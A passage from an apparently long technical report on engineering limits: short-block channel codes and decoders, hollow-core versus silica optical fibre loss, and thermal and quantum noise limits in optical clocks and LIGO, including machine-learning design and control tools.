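The block can therefore carry about 189 bits of data, while capacity alone would suggest 250. The penalty shrinks slowly, roughly with the square root of the length:

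| Block length (bits) | Highest rate | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.313 | 63% |
| 500 | 0.379 | 76% |
| 3,200 | 0.450 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.491 | 98% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.499 | 99.8% |

The formula is an approximation, but Polyanskiy and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on how much data a block can carry. For this channel, the bounds differ by only 3 to 4 bits. The upper bound applies to any code with any decoder, so a better design cannot remove the penalty.

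Comparing a short code with capacity makes the code look worse than it is. Polyanskiy and colleagues found that in one family of LDPC codes, longer codes came closer to capacity but not to the limit for their length. They estimated in 2010 that about half the gap between the best codes and capacity was unavoidable and that better codes could close the other half.

### The best short codes

Some short codes have since closed nearly all of that half. *Multipoint Code-Weight Sphere Decoding* (2026) cites work on short polar codes that come within 0.025 dB of the approximation, so they need about 0.6% more power. Even BCH codes, an algebraic family from around 1960, can approach the short-block limit with a nearly optimal decoder, according to *Policy-Guided MCTS for near Maximum-Likelihood Decoding of Short Codes* (2025), but the work of decoding them this way grows exponentially with their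 length.

The remaining problem is therefore mostly decoding good codes efficiently. A common decoder for polar codes keeps a list of candidate messages and drops the least likely as it goes. *An SCL-Aware Design of PAC Codes* (2026), which studies a refinement of polar codes, warns that the list needed for nearly optimal results may be too long for practical use. *Multipoint Code-Weight Sphere Decoding* proposes a decoder that searches in parallel. In simulations, the decoder was nearly optimal on several kinds of code and had a fixed maximum delay.

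Machine learning can shorten the search. *Policy-Guided MCTS* trained a decoder to choose which patterns of errors to try first. On a 48-bit code with 24 data bits in heavy noise, the decoder found the best answer in fewer than 200 tries, while a conventional search needed more than 5,000. Choosing each try also takes computation, so the energy saving is probably smaller than the reduction in tries.

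Researchers also use machine learning to find new codes. *Machine learning discovers new champion codes* (2025) reports codes with record minimum distances for their size. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) used a language model to guide a similar search among binary codes, and *ZeroCode* (2026) used reinforcement learning to build codes starting from a matrix of zeros. These searches may produce useful codes, but decades of algebraic coding showed that a larger minimum distance does not by itself bring a code close to capacity. Where existing codes are already within 0.025 dB of the limit, a new one could save at most 0.6% of the power.

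Designing a code to suit a simple decoder may be more useful. *Learning Linear Block Codes with Gradient Quantization* (2025) describes earlier work in which a genetic algorithm designed short block codes this way. These codes were competitive with 5G's polar codes when both used the same decoder.

### Decoding energy and delay

LDPC decoders are fast because they can process many bits at once. *A 14ns-Latency 9Gb/s 0.44mm² 62pJ/b Short-Blocklength LDPC Decoder ASIC in 22FDX* (2025) describes a chip for short blocks that adds a delay of only 14 nanoseconds. It decodes 9 billion bits per second and uses 62 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, or about 0.56 watts at full speed. But LDPC codes usually correct errors less well in short blocks. Polar list decoders do better there but are slower because they process bits in order.

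In advanced chips, moving and storing data takes much more energy than calculating with it, as Bezner, Cil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G*. LDPC decoders move a lot of data because the connections in their graphs are nearly random. Heat also limits how much power a chip can use, and a chip already at that limit can decode ten times as many bits per second only if each bit takes a tenth of the energy. Bezner and colleagues expect 6G to need about a tenfold improvement in energy efficiency, along with decoding delays below a millisecond.

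The chip's 62 picojoules are about 20 billion times the minimum energy a receiver must collect per bit at room temperature, as set by the −1.59 dB limit. A transmitter has to send far more than that minimum because most of its signal misses the receiver's antenna. On a short link, though, a complex decoder can use more energy than its better code saves at the transmitter.

### Raising the capacity

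Peak data rates in mobile standards rose from 14.4 kilobits per second in 1991 to 20 gigabits per second in 2018, a factor of 1.4 million. Most of this increase came from changes to the communication channel. Better codes contributed very little, because even a perfect code reduces the energy needed by at most a factor of 13.

Shannon's formula shows which changes help most. Take a 100-megahertz link with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise:

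| Change | Capacity (megabits per second) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 997 | – |
| Signal power up by 0.04 dB | 998 | 0.1% |
| Signal power doubled | 1,097 | 10% |
| Bandwidth doubled, same signal power | 1,794 | 80% |
| Four separate paths sharing the same signal power | 3,189 | 220% |

Extra power raises capacity only a little because power is inside the logarithm in Shannon's formula. Power also determines how many signal levels a transmitter can usefully combine. Shafi and colleagues report that sending 10 bits per symbol takes a signal about 25 dB above the noise, and 12 bits takes 36 dB, which is uncommon across a mobile cell. Sending low-power symbols more often than high-power ones can save up to 1.53 dB.

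Extra bandwidth adds the most capacity when the signal is strong. If the signal is only as strong as the noise, doubling the bandwidth at the same signal power adds 17% to the capacity, and even unlimited bandwidth would add only 44%. Plans for 6G would widen channels to 400 megahertz, at frequencies around 7 gigahertz. An optical fibre has far more bandwidth than that, and its glass absorbs very little light.

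Several antennas at each end can create separate paths in the same band. Signals that bounce off different objects arrive in different combinations at each antenna, so the receiver can separate the streams mathematically. Shafi and colleagues see antennas as the largest remaining opportunity in mobile radio, but they need surroundings that provide enough distinct paths. In their measurements of 5G cells, links carried three streams much more often than four, even with strong signals. The base station also has to keep measuring the paths, which is hard when a phone at the edge of the cell sends only a weak signal. More receiving antennas can also greatly shorten the blocks a link needs, according to *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025).

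Shafi and colleagues found that the 5G cells they measured operated close to capacity at high signal strength, after allowing for the gaps between frequency bands, the time reserved for signals from phones, and control messages. By their approximate figures, these take up about 40% of what the channel could carry, and no error-correcting code can recover that share.

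## Optical fibre and the loss limit of glass

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. The light fades as it travels, so long cables need an amplifier every few dozen kilometres. The best glass fibres lose about 0.14 dB per kilometre, which is close to the least that pure silica allows, and they have barely improved since the 1980s. This limit is specific to the design, because it applies only to light travelling through glass. Hollow-core fibres carry light through air, and the best one now loses 0.032 dB per kilometre.

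### Why light fades in glass

The density of molten silica varies slightly from place to place, and these variations freeze in when the glass cools. They are much smaller than a wavelength of light, and each one deflects a little light out of the fibre. This effect, called Rayleigh scattering, also makes the sky blue. The scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength reduces it by a factor of 16.

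Very long wavelengths have a different problem. Infrared light makes the atoms in the glass vibrate, which turns the light into heat. Numkam Fokoua, Mousavi and colleagues (2023), in *Loss in hollow-core optical fibers*, give approximate formulas for both losses in decibels per kilometre, with the wavelength λ in micrometres:

scattering = 0.11 × (1.55/λ)⁴

absorption = 6 × 10¹¹ × exp(−48/λ)

| Wavelength (nm) | Scattering (dB/km) | Absorption (dB/km) | Total (dB/km) |
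|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.222 |
| 1,530 | 0.116 | 0.014 | 0.130 |
| 1,550 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.131 |
| 1,700 | 0.076 | 0.328 | 0.404 |

The total is lowest at about 1,530 nanometres, but it changes little between there and 1,550, where most long-distance links operate.

Engineers came close to this minimum quickly. Kanamori (2021), in *Transmission Loss of Optical Fibers*, traces the history from 1970, when Corning reported a fibre that lost 20 dB per kilometre, leaving only 1% of the light after one kilometre. Most of the early work went into removing impurities, especially traces of water, and by 1980 the loss was down to 0.20 dB per kilometre. Makers then stopped adding germanium to the core, because the uneven mixture also scattered light. That reduced the loss to 0.154 dB per kilometre in 1986.

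Over the next 38 years the loss fell by only another 9%. Sato, Kawaguchi and colleagues report the present record for silica, 0.1397 dB per kilometre, in *Ultra-low-loss Silica-core Fiber with 0.1397dB/km*. They achieved it partly by lowering the temperature at which the density variations freeze in. Drawing the fibre slowly helps because it gives the glass more time to settle, but it also reduces the factory's output. Numkam Fokoua and colleagues consider a large improvement on 0.14 dB per kilometre unlikely.

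Other glasses looked promising because they soften at lower temperatures, and in theory some scatter almost ten times less light than silica. But they are hard to purify and tend to crystallise when drawn into fibre. The best fibres made from them lose about 1,000 times more light than their own scattering limit (Sakr, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Hollow core optical fibres with comparable attenuation to silica fibres*).

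### Guiding light through air

Air scatters nearly 1,000 times less light than glass, but light is hard to confine in an air core. An ordinary fibre has a core with a slightly higher refractive index than the glass around it, so light travels more slowly in the core. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle therefore reflects back completely. Air has a lower refractive index than glass, so in a simple glass tube some light would escape into the wall at every reflection.

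The first solution, in 1999, was to surround the hollow core with a honeycomb of tiny air holes, whose regular pattern kept certain wavelengths from spreading outwards. The first sample was 40 millimetres long. Later versions reduced the loss to about 1.2 dB per kilometre, but the honeycomb had many glass surfaces close to the light, and their roughness scattered it. Researchers concluded that this scattering would keep the loss at five to six times that of silica.

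Today's hollow-core fibres use a few thin glass membranes instead. Light reflects from both surfaces of a membrane. At some wavelengths the two reflections cancel and the light passes through, while at others they reinforce and the light returns to the core. In Physics World's *New hollow-core fibres break a 40-year limit on light transmission* (2025), Francesco Poletti, who leads the research at the University of Southampton, compares the membranes to a soap bubble, which looks coloured because its thin film also reflects some wavelengths and lets others through.

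For a membrane of thickness t and refractive index n, the longest wavelength that passes straight through is

2t√(n² − 1)

Silica has a refractive index of about 1.45, so the longest resonant wavelength of a membrane 500 nanometres thick is about 1,050 nanometres. At 1,550 nanometres the membrane reflects well. Designers can therefore choose the wavelength at which a hollow-core fibre works best by changing the membrane thickness, whereas the best wavelength for a solid fibre depends on the chemistry of silica.

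A single membrane still lets some light through, so designers surround the core with a ring of thin tubes and put smaller tubes inside them. Each wall reflects back part of the light that passed through the one before. Loss in hollow-core fibres fell from 1.3 dB per kilometre in 2018, nine times that of the best silica fibre, to 0.28 in 2020 and 0.174 in 2022.

### Leakage, roughness and bending

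Light leaves a hollow core in three main ways. It leaks between and through the membranes. It scatters from their surfaces, which have ripples less than a nanometre high that froze in place as the glass cooled. It also escapes at microbends, tiny kinks that form where something presses on the fibre, such as a rough drum or another part of the cable.

Less light touches the glass in a wider core, so surface scattering falls roughly with the cube of the core's diameter, and leakage falls even faster. But microbending losses rise steeply with diameter, so each wavelength has a best core size. For a core 35 micrometres wide, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues estimated losses of 0.02 dB per kilometre from leakage, 0.03 from surface scattering and 0.02 from microbending.

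The Southampton researchers could not measure the roughness of the membranes or the pressure on the fibre accurately enough to calculate these losses directly, so they made fifteen fibres with slightly different dimensions and measured the loss of each. They then adjusted four unknown numbers in their model until it matched all fifteen measurements. The model predicted that cores between 25 and 36 micrometres wide could reduce the total loss to below 0.1 dB per kilometre.

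To make such a fibre, the researchers stacked glass tubes inside a larger one, fused them together and drew the stack out in two stages until it was as thin as a hair. They controlled the gas pressure in each region separately, which kept the tubes from collapsing.

### The 2025 result

Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, most of whom now work for Microsoft, published *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* in Nature Photonics in September 2025. The paper describes a fibre with a core 29 micrometres wide and five sets of three nested tubes. The fibre loses 0.091 dB per kilometre at 1,550 nanometres.

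Losses this low are hard to measure. The team's first fibre was only 4.12 kilometres long, so it should have lost less than a tenth of the light, and small errors at the connections could noticeably affect the result. Three methods gave losses ranging from 0.055 to 0.11 dB per kilometre. The team then made a 15-kilometre fibre, measured the light that came through it, cut the fibre down to 20 metres and measured again. Four such tests averaged 0.091 dB per kilometre, and a separate test that timed the echoes of light pulses gave 0.095.

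A fibre that loses α decibels per kilometre delivers a fraction 10^(−αL/10) of the light after L kilometres. Over 100 kilometres, record silica loses 14 dB and the 2025 fibre 9.1 dB:

| Fibre | Loss (dB/km) | Light left after 100 km | Distance at which half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary silica | 0.20 | 1% | 15 km |
| Record silica | 0.14 | 4% | 22 km |
| Hollow core, 2025 paper | 0.091 | 12% | 33 km |
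| Hollow core, 2026 record | 0.032 | 48% | 94 km |

The 2025 fibre also keeps its loss below 0.2 dB per kilometre over a wider range of frequencies, 66 terahertz compared with 26 for the best silica fibres, although these figures leave out narrow bands where gases in the core absorb light. Because light travels about 45% faster in air than in glass, a signal takes about 3.3 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres instead of 4.9, an improvement that better glass could hardly have provided.

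### What the lower loss is worth

An operator could use the lower loss to place amplifiers further apart. A silica link with amplifiers every 100 kilometres loses 14 dB between them, and the 2025 fibre could run 154 kilometres before losing as much. Keeping the 100-kilometre spacing would instead deliver about three times the signal power (4.9 dB more). By Shannon's capacity formula, that would add at most 1.6 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth if the noise stays the same.

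Hollow-core fibres can also carry much stronger signals. Intense light slightly changes the refractive index of glass, so the channels in a silica fibre disturb one another, and raising the power above roughly 1 to 1.6 milliwatts per channel makes reception worse. Based on figures in *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026), this effect is about 2,600 times weaker in hollow-core fibre. Experiments have sent total powers of 1 to 2.8 watts into hollow-core fibres.

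Most of the extra bandwidth is not yet usable. Today's long-distance links use about 10 terahertz because their amplifiers cover only that range. Researchers have built wider-band amplifiers for other wavelengths, but Saber and Jiang say the equipment needed to use those bands is mostly missing or immature.

### Hollow-core fibre in 2026

The record has fallen quickly. In April 2025, before the Nature Photonics paper appeared, the Chinese manufacturer YOFC announced a loss of 0.05 dB per kilometre and single fibres more than 20 kilometres long (YOFC, 2025). A conference paper later that year reported 0.052 over 40 kilometres and 0.076 over 83, according to *Design of Angular-offset Interstitial-Tube-Assisted Hollow-Core Fibers with Ultrahigh Mode Purity* (2026). In September 2026 YOFC announced 0.032, according to a Chinese news report, Kuai Keji's *YOFC's Hollow-Core Fibre Reaches 0.032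 dB/km* (2026). The report does not give the fibre's length, which matters because Saber and Jiang warn that different methods can disagree by tens of percent at such low losses. Even if the true figure were 50% higher, the fibre would lose only about a third as much as the best silica.

Long links do not yet match the records. In November 2026 China Telecom, YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE sent 64 terabits per second in each direction over 1,007 kilometres of hollow-core fibre. Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026) quotes the technicians as saying this doubles the capacity of the best solid fibres and extends their reach by 60%. Cui's *They Built a "Gas Highway" for Light* (2026) reports a loss below 0.1 dB per kilometre along the whole link. Earlier low-loss fibres were too short and too expensive for a test of this size.

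The team also replaced the air in the fibre with argon, because the carbon dioxide and water vapour in air absorb light in very narrow bands. The strongest of these bands can add 0.5 dB of loss per kilometre. That hardly matters in a short fibre, but over 100 kilometres it would add 50 dB and make any channel at that wavelength unusable.

Commercial use has begun on a small scale. Microsoft uses hollow-core fibre in its own network, and a commercial line connects Shenzhen and Hong Kong. By September 2026 YOFC had delivered more than 10,000 kilometres and completed over 13 commercial and pilot projects. For comparison, Sakr and colleagues put world production of all optical fibre at over 400 million kilometres a year in 2020. Physics World reported in 2025 that the main difficulty was making thousands of kilometres at low cost. According to AAP, YOFC says it can now produce long fibres with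 losses below 0.1 dB per kilometre at commercial scale.

### What limits hollow-core fibre now

Nobody has found a firm lower limit on the loss of a hollow-core fibre. Scattering in the air is negligible, and pumping the air out would remove it. Numkam Fokoua and colleagues point out that if bending and size did not matter, a designer could make the loss as low as desired by widening the core. In practice the fibre has to bend and fit into a cable, which limits how wide the core can be.

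Petrovich and colleagues modelled wider cores in thicker, stiffer fibres that resist microbending. Surface scattering then causes most of the remaining loss:

| Core diameter (micrometres) | Predicted loss (dB/km) | Bend radius at which the loss doubles (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 29.5 | 0.07 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 16 |

They think that stiffer fibres might approach 0.01 dB per kilometre. Such forecasts depend on how well makers can control bending. In 2023 Numkam Fokoua and colleagues predicted a loss of about 0.055 dB per kilometre at 1,550 nanometres, assuming that better coatings and cables would halve the microbending loss. YOFC's record is already well below that. With a tenfold reduction in microbending, Numkam Fokoua's group predicted a minimum loss of about 0.02 dB per kilometre at a wavelength near 2,200 nanometres, where infrared absorption in the membranes starts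 to matter even though very little of the light touches them.

Over long distances, signal quality can matter as much as signal strength. A little light strays into slower paths through the core and rejoins the main signal as a faint, delayed echo. Extra power does not help, because it strengthens the echo too. One poor splice can spoil a whole link, so makers need fibres that are uniform over long lengths. In one experiment, a fibre with very weak echoes carried data 6,660 kilometres.

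Thick fibres are also a problem for cables that pack many strands together. *First Triple Nested Antiresonant Nodeless Hollow Core Fiber* (2025) describes a hollow-core fibre with a coating 250 micrometres across, the usual size for glass fibres. It lost 0.25 dB per kilometre, slightly more than ordinary silica fibre.

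## Measurement at the limits of thermal and quantum noise

Noise is random variation in a signal, and it limits how precisely an instrument can measure. Some of it comes from heat and some from quantum effects. Today's best atomic clock would be wrong by about a twentieth of a second over the age of the universe. The LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves, have reduced their quantum noise below a level that physicists once considered an absolute limit. This reduction improves their measurements only a little, because other noise is stronger at the same frequencies.

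### Thermal noise, shot noise and averaging

Electrons in a warm conductor move about at random, which produces a small fluctuating voltage. At temperature T and over a bandwidth B, the most noise power that the conductor can pass to a receiver is

kTB

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 290 K this comes to 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts in a 1-megahertz channel. Cooling a component to 20 K makes its thermal noise about 15 times weaker, so radio astronomers cool their receivers.

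The formula applies only when a photon carries much less energy than kT, as in radio. A photon from LIGO's infrared laser carries about 47 times kT at room temperature, so warm surroundings emit almost no light at that wavelength. The main noise in a good laser beam is shot noise, caused by photons arriving at random times. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, which is 1% of the total for 10,000 photons and 0.1% for a million.

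The error of an average of N independent measurements also falls as 1/√N, because some measurements are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Halving the error takes four times as many measurements.

This limit applies only to designs in which the particles are independent. Entangled particles share a quantum state, so their errors can cancel more completely, and in principle the error can fall as 1/N. A hundred entangled atoms could be up to a hundred times as precise as one atom, compared with ten times for independent atoms. But losing a single particle can destroy the advantage of the most strongly entangled states.

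### Optical clocks

An optical clock keeps a laser tuned to the frequency at which an atom jumps between two energy levels, and counts the oscillations of the light. The clock probes the atom with the laser slightly above and slightly below the expected frequency, and compares how often the atom jumps. If the two rates differ, the laser has drifted and the clock corrects it. Each probe of one atom shows only whether it jumped, so a clock with a single atom has to average over many probes.

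Researchers therefore rate clocks in two ways. Systematic uncertainty describes how well they know the effects that shift the atom's frequency, such as magnetic fields. Instability describes the random scatter, which falls as 1/√τ, where τ is the averaging time in seconds.

Marshall, Rodriguez Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Stability Single-Ion Clock with 5.5×10⁻¹⁹ Systematic Uncertainty*, describe a clock that uses one aluminium ion, an atom with an electric charge. Its instability is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶/√τ. The scatter falls to the level of the systematic uncertainty after

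(3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹)² = 405,000 seconds

or 4.7 days. NIST, the US standards institute that built the clock, gives the time needed to measure to the 19th decimal place as a day and a half, but by then the scatter is still about 1 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Quantum physics sets a minimum for the scatter. If a clock probes N independent atoms for T seconds at a time, and their jump has frequency f, the scatter after τ seconds is at least

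1 / (2πf√(NTτ))

For one aluminium ion and one-second probes, the formula gives a scatter of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶/√τ. The real clock has 2.5 times as much scatter, so an ideal clock with the same ion and probe time would reach the same precision in about a sixth of the time. Longer probes account for much of the clock's recent progress. Marshall and colleagues extended the probe time from 0.15 seconds to 1 second by steadying their laser with light sent through 3.6 kilometres of fibre from another laboratory. By the formula, that should reduce the scatter by a factor of 2.6, and they report a threefold improvement over earlier aluminium clocks.

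Using more atoms also speeds up averaging. Eight to ten independent ions should ideally average eight to ten times faster than one. *A multi-ion optical clock with 5×10⁻¹⁹ uncertainty* (Filzinger, Steinel and colleagues, 2026) reports a factor of 4.8 with strontium ions. Clocks that hold thousands of uncharged atoms in a lattice of laser light have an instability of about 10⁻¹⁷/√τ, according to *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026), but the most accurate clocks still use ions.

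The aluminium clock no longer holds the accuracy record:

| Ion | Year | Systematic uncertainty (× 10⁻¹⁹) | Largest source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 2025 | 5.5 | Motion of the ion |
| Strontium (eight to ten ions) | 2026 | 5.3 | Heat radiation |
| Calcium | 2026 | 4.4 | Heat radiation |
| Lutetium | 2026 | 1.2 | Heat radiation |

Objects at room temperature give off infrared radiation that slightly shifts the ion's energy levels. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Liquid-Nitrogen-Cooled ⁴⁰Ca⁺ Ion Optical Clock with a Systematic Uncertainty of 4.6×10⁻¹⁹*, cooled the calcium ion's surroundings to about −194 °C, which weakened the radiation roughly 200-fold. They later improved the uncertainty to 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The lutetium clock works at room temperature, but the radiation shifts lutetium's frequency nearly 400 times less than it shifts the strontium ion's.

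Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Singapore scientists build world's most accurate atomic clock* (2026) announced the lutetium result in September. Arnold, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lu⁺ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit*, built two lutetium clocks and compared them for 200 hours. The clocks agreed to within the random scatter of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. The main obstacle now is slow averaging. At the comparison's instability of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶/√τ, reducing the scatter to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ would take 185 days. Arnold and colleagues expect that a better measurement of how lutetium responds to heat radiation would reduce the systematic uncertainty to around 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but checking that by comparing the clocks would take even longer.

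Gravity makes it hard to compare clocks in different places. A clock runs faster by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ for each centimetre of height, so the lutetium clock's uncertainty corresponds to a height difference of about a millimetre. Surveyors know the relative heights of distant laboratories only to within a few centimetres, so researchers have to bring clocks to the same site to test them at this level.

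### The standard quantum limit

Measuring the position of a mirror with light involves a trade-off, because the light also pushes the mirror. This matters at the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which has detectors at Livingston, Louisiana, and Hanford, Washington. Each detector sends laser beams along two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms with 40-kilogram mirrors hanging at the ends. A passing gravitational wave, for example from two colliding black holes, stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the returning beams combine. Such instruments can measure changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton (Goda, Miyakawa and colleagues, 2008, *A Quantum-Enhanced Prototype Gravitational-Wave Detector*).

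Making the laser four times as powerful halves the error that shot noise causes in the measured position. But photons hit the mirror at random times, so they push it unevenly, and quadrupling the power doubles the random part of this push. Shot noise therefore causes more of the error at low power, and the random push causes more at high power. The total error is smallest when the two contribute equally, and this minimum is the standard quantum limit.

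Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector*, derive the limit from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Measuring a mirror's position to within Δx disturbs its momentum by at least ħ/(2Δx), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the mirror has mass m, then after a time t the disturbance has made its position uncertain by a further ħt/(2mΔx). The two uncertainties are equal when

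Δx = √(ħt/2m)

For a 40-kilogram mirror and a hundredth of a second, the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The laser's power does not appear in the formula, so changing the power cannot lower the limit. A mirror four times as heavy would halve it.

*Quantum limits in interferometric measurements* shows that a measurement can in principle beat the standard quantum limit, which physicists had "generally admitted" as the ultimate one. The derivation of the limit treats the counting error and the push as unrelated. If a designer can link them so that they partly cancel, the total error can fall below the limit. The limit therefore applies specifically to designs that use ordinary laser light in the ordinary way.

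### Squeezed light at LIGO

Even in complete darkness, the electromagnetic field fluctuates slightly. These fluctuations enter LIGO through the output port, where light leaves for the detector, and cause both the shot noise and the uneven push. Physicists cannot remove them, but they can reduce the uncertainty in the wave's timing, or phase, by accepting more uncertainty in its strength, or amplitude. This is called squeezing. LIGO's squeezer is a crystal that turns photons of green light into linked pairs of infrared ones. The resulting faint light enters through the output port.

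Goda and colleagues used squeezed light in 2008 to make a prototype detector 44% more sensitive at frequencies where shot noise dominated. LIGO adopted the method in 2019, squeezing the light's phase. This reduced shot noise at high frequencies but increased the fluctuations in amplitude, which shook the mirrors more and added noise at low frequencies.

To fix this, LIGO has squeezed the light differently at different frequencies since May 2023. The squeezed light first reflects off a filter cavity, a pair of mirrors 300 metres apart. Light close to the cavity's resonant frequency spends time between the mirrors and comes back with a shifted phase, while other light reflects immediately. This makes the light's amplitude steadier at low frequencies, where its push on the interferometer's mirrors matters most, and its phase steadier at high frequencies.

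With this arrangement, Jia and colleagues found that quantum noise at Livingston was below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz, by up to 3 dB. They had to infer this because other noise at these frequencies was about twice as large in amplitude. They first measured the total noise without squeezing and subtracted a model of the quantum noise to estimate the other noise. They then measured again with squeezing on and subtracted that estimate. To check the model, they squeezed the light in 11 different ways and found one description of the detector that fitted all the results.

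LIGO's total noise did not fall below the limit. *Macroscopic quantum mechanics in gravitational-wave observatories and beyond* (2022) lists the other main sources as thermal motion of the mirrors' surfaces and suspensions, ground vibrations, and noise from the control system. When independent noises combine, the squares of their amplitudes add. If the quantum noise has an amplitude of 1 and the rest 2, the total is √5, or about 2.24. Removing the quantum noise in that case would lower the total by only 11%.

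The filter cavity could also work better. Its designers expected the two kinds of quantum noise to be equal at 59 hertz, but Jia and colleagues found they are equal at 37 hertz. As a result, the cavity rotates the squeezing by slightly the wrong amount between about 20 and 200 hertz.

### Optical loss and the volume of space surveyed

Squeezed light has low noise because its photons are linked. When a mirror or lens absorbs or scatters some of them, ordinary fluctuations take their place. Suppose the squeezer reduces the noise power to a fraction s of its normal value, and the light then loses a fraction L of its power on the way to the detector. The remaining noise power, as a fraction of normal, is

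(1 − L)s + L

Even perfect squeezing (s = 0) leaves a fraction L of the noise, so a 20% loss limits the improvement to a factor of 5, or 7 dB.

| Optical loss | Noise reduction with 10 dB of squeezing | With 20 dB | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 dB | 5.1 dB | 5.2 dB |
| 20% | 5.5 dB | 6.8 dB | 7.0 dB |
| 10% | 7.2 dB | 9.6 dB | 10.0 dB |
| 5% | 8.4 dB | 12.3 dB | 13.0 dB |

In a detector with 20% loss and 10 dB of squeezing, halving the loss would reduce quantum noise more than doubling the squeezing to 20 dB. Squeezing lowers quantum noise at LIGO Livingston by 5.6 dB at kilohertz frequencies. The target for the next generation of detectors is 10 dB, which requires a total loss below 10% across all the components in the squeezed light's path.

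Small reductions in noise matter because the number of collisions a gravitational-wave detector finds depends on the volume of space it surveys. A wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to the distance it has travelled, so halving the amplitude of the noise doubles the detector's range and multiplies the volume by 8, as *Frequency-Dependent Squeezing for Advanced LIGO* (2020) points out. A 3 dB cut halves the noise power, which reduces the noise amplitude by a factor of 1.41. If LIGO's total noise fell by 3 dB at every frequency, the volume would grow by a factor of 1.41³, or 2.8, and the detectors would find about 2.8 times as many collisions.

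Actual gains are smaller because squeezing reduces only quantum noise. *Ground Based Gravitational Wave Astronomy in the Asian Region* (2020) reports that the first squeezers achieved 2.7 dB at Livingston and 2.0 dB at Hanford, raising detection rates by 50% and 40%. After filter cavities were added, MIT News' *LIGO surpasses the quantum limit* put the expected increase in the detection rate at about 60%, which corresponds to a range only 17% longer.

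### A computer search for detector layouts

Two AI projects have tested how much LIGO's human-made design could be improved. In the first, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. They estimate that ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, far too many to optimise one by one.

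The Urania program starts with a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can change the layout by gradually adjusting numerical settings. It simulates the detector, adjusts the settings to reduce noise, and then removes parts that contribute nothing. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

Researchers found 50 detector layouts with less noise than Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO, even after re-tuning Voyager for each task. Compared with the original Voyager design, the quantum-limited sensitivity was 3 to 5 times better in the chosen frequency bands. The best layout for studying the aftermath of neutron star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager, which would increase the volume surveyed nearly 70-fold.

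Some of the layouts use effects that LIGO's operators try to suppress. One, designed to detect supernovae, has 10-gram mirrors, which light moves easily. In the simulation, this movement amplified the gravitational-wave signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise.

Nobody has built any of these detectors. The simulations assumed 10 dB of squeezing and a loss of only 5 millionths of the light at each element. The researchers calculated that thermal noise was "unacceptably high" in the simplified layouts with short cavities between lightweight mirrors, and had to redesign those layouts with cavities at least 5 metres long. The layout for general use would also need better mirror coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists other noise that the model leaves out, including ground vibrations, thermal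 motion of the suspensions and noise from aligning the mirrors.

The search therefore found considerable room to reduce quantum noise, but a real detector would gain less unless engineers also reduced the other noise. Nobody knows the best possible layout, so nobody knows how much improvement remains. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) later replaced much of the slow simulation with a neural network, which could make larger searches practical.

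### A learned controller for LIGO's mirrors

Researchers ran the second AI system on LIGO itself. LIGO's mirrors hang from pendulums, and the hundreds of kilowatts of light striking them can tilt them out of line. A control system measures and corrects the tilt, but between 10 and 30 hertz its sensors pick up mostly noise, which the controller passes on to the mirrors. A weaker controller would add less noise but might let the mirrors swing out of alignment.

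Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural network to manage this trade-off. They trained it on a simulated mirror, where a high score required keeping the mirror aligned while adding little noise at the frequencies LIGO observes. They varied the simulated ground vibrations and the mirror's instability so that the network would work under real conditions. They then used the network, without further training, as the only controller of the most difficult alignment loop at Livingston for well over an hour in total.

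Noise from that loop fell more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz, and up to 100-fold in parts of that range. It is now well below the quantum noise caused by light pushing the mirrors, so reducing it further would help little. But LIGO has many other control loops and sources of noise, and the test did not show that the observatory's overall sensitivity improved. Buchli and colleagues expect it to improve if LIGO uses the method more widely.

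The network may not have outperformed the best conventional controller on noise alone. Buchli and colleagues also used standard optimisation to design simpler, linear controllers, which performed about as well in simulation. The team considered these controllers too risky to run at the observatory because they were themselves unstable and reacted too aggressively to disturbances.

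## Algorithms that match proven lower bounds, and bounds that fell

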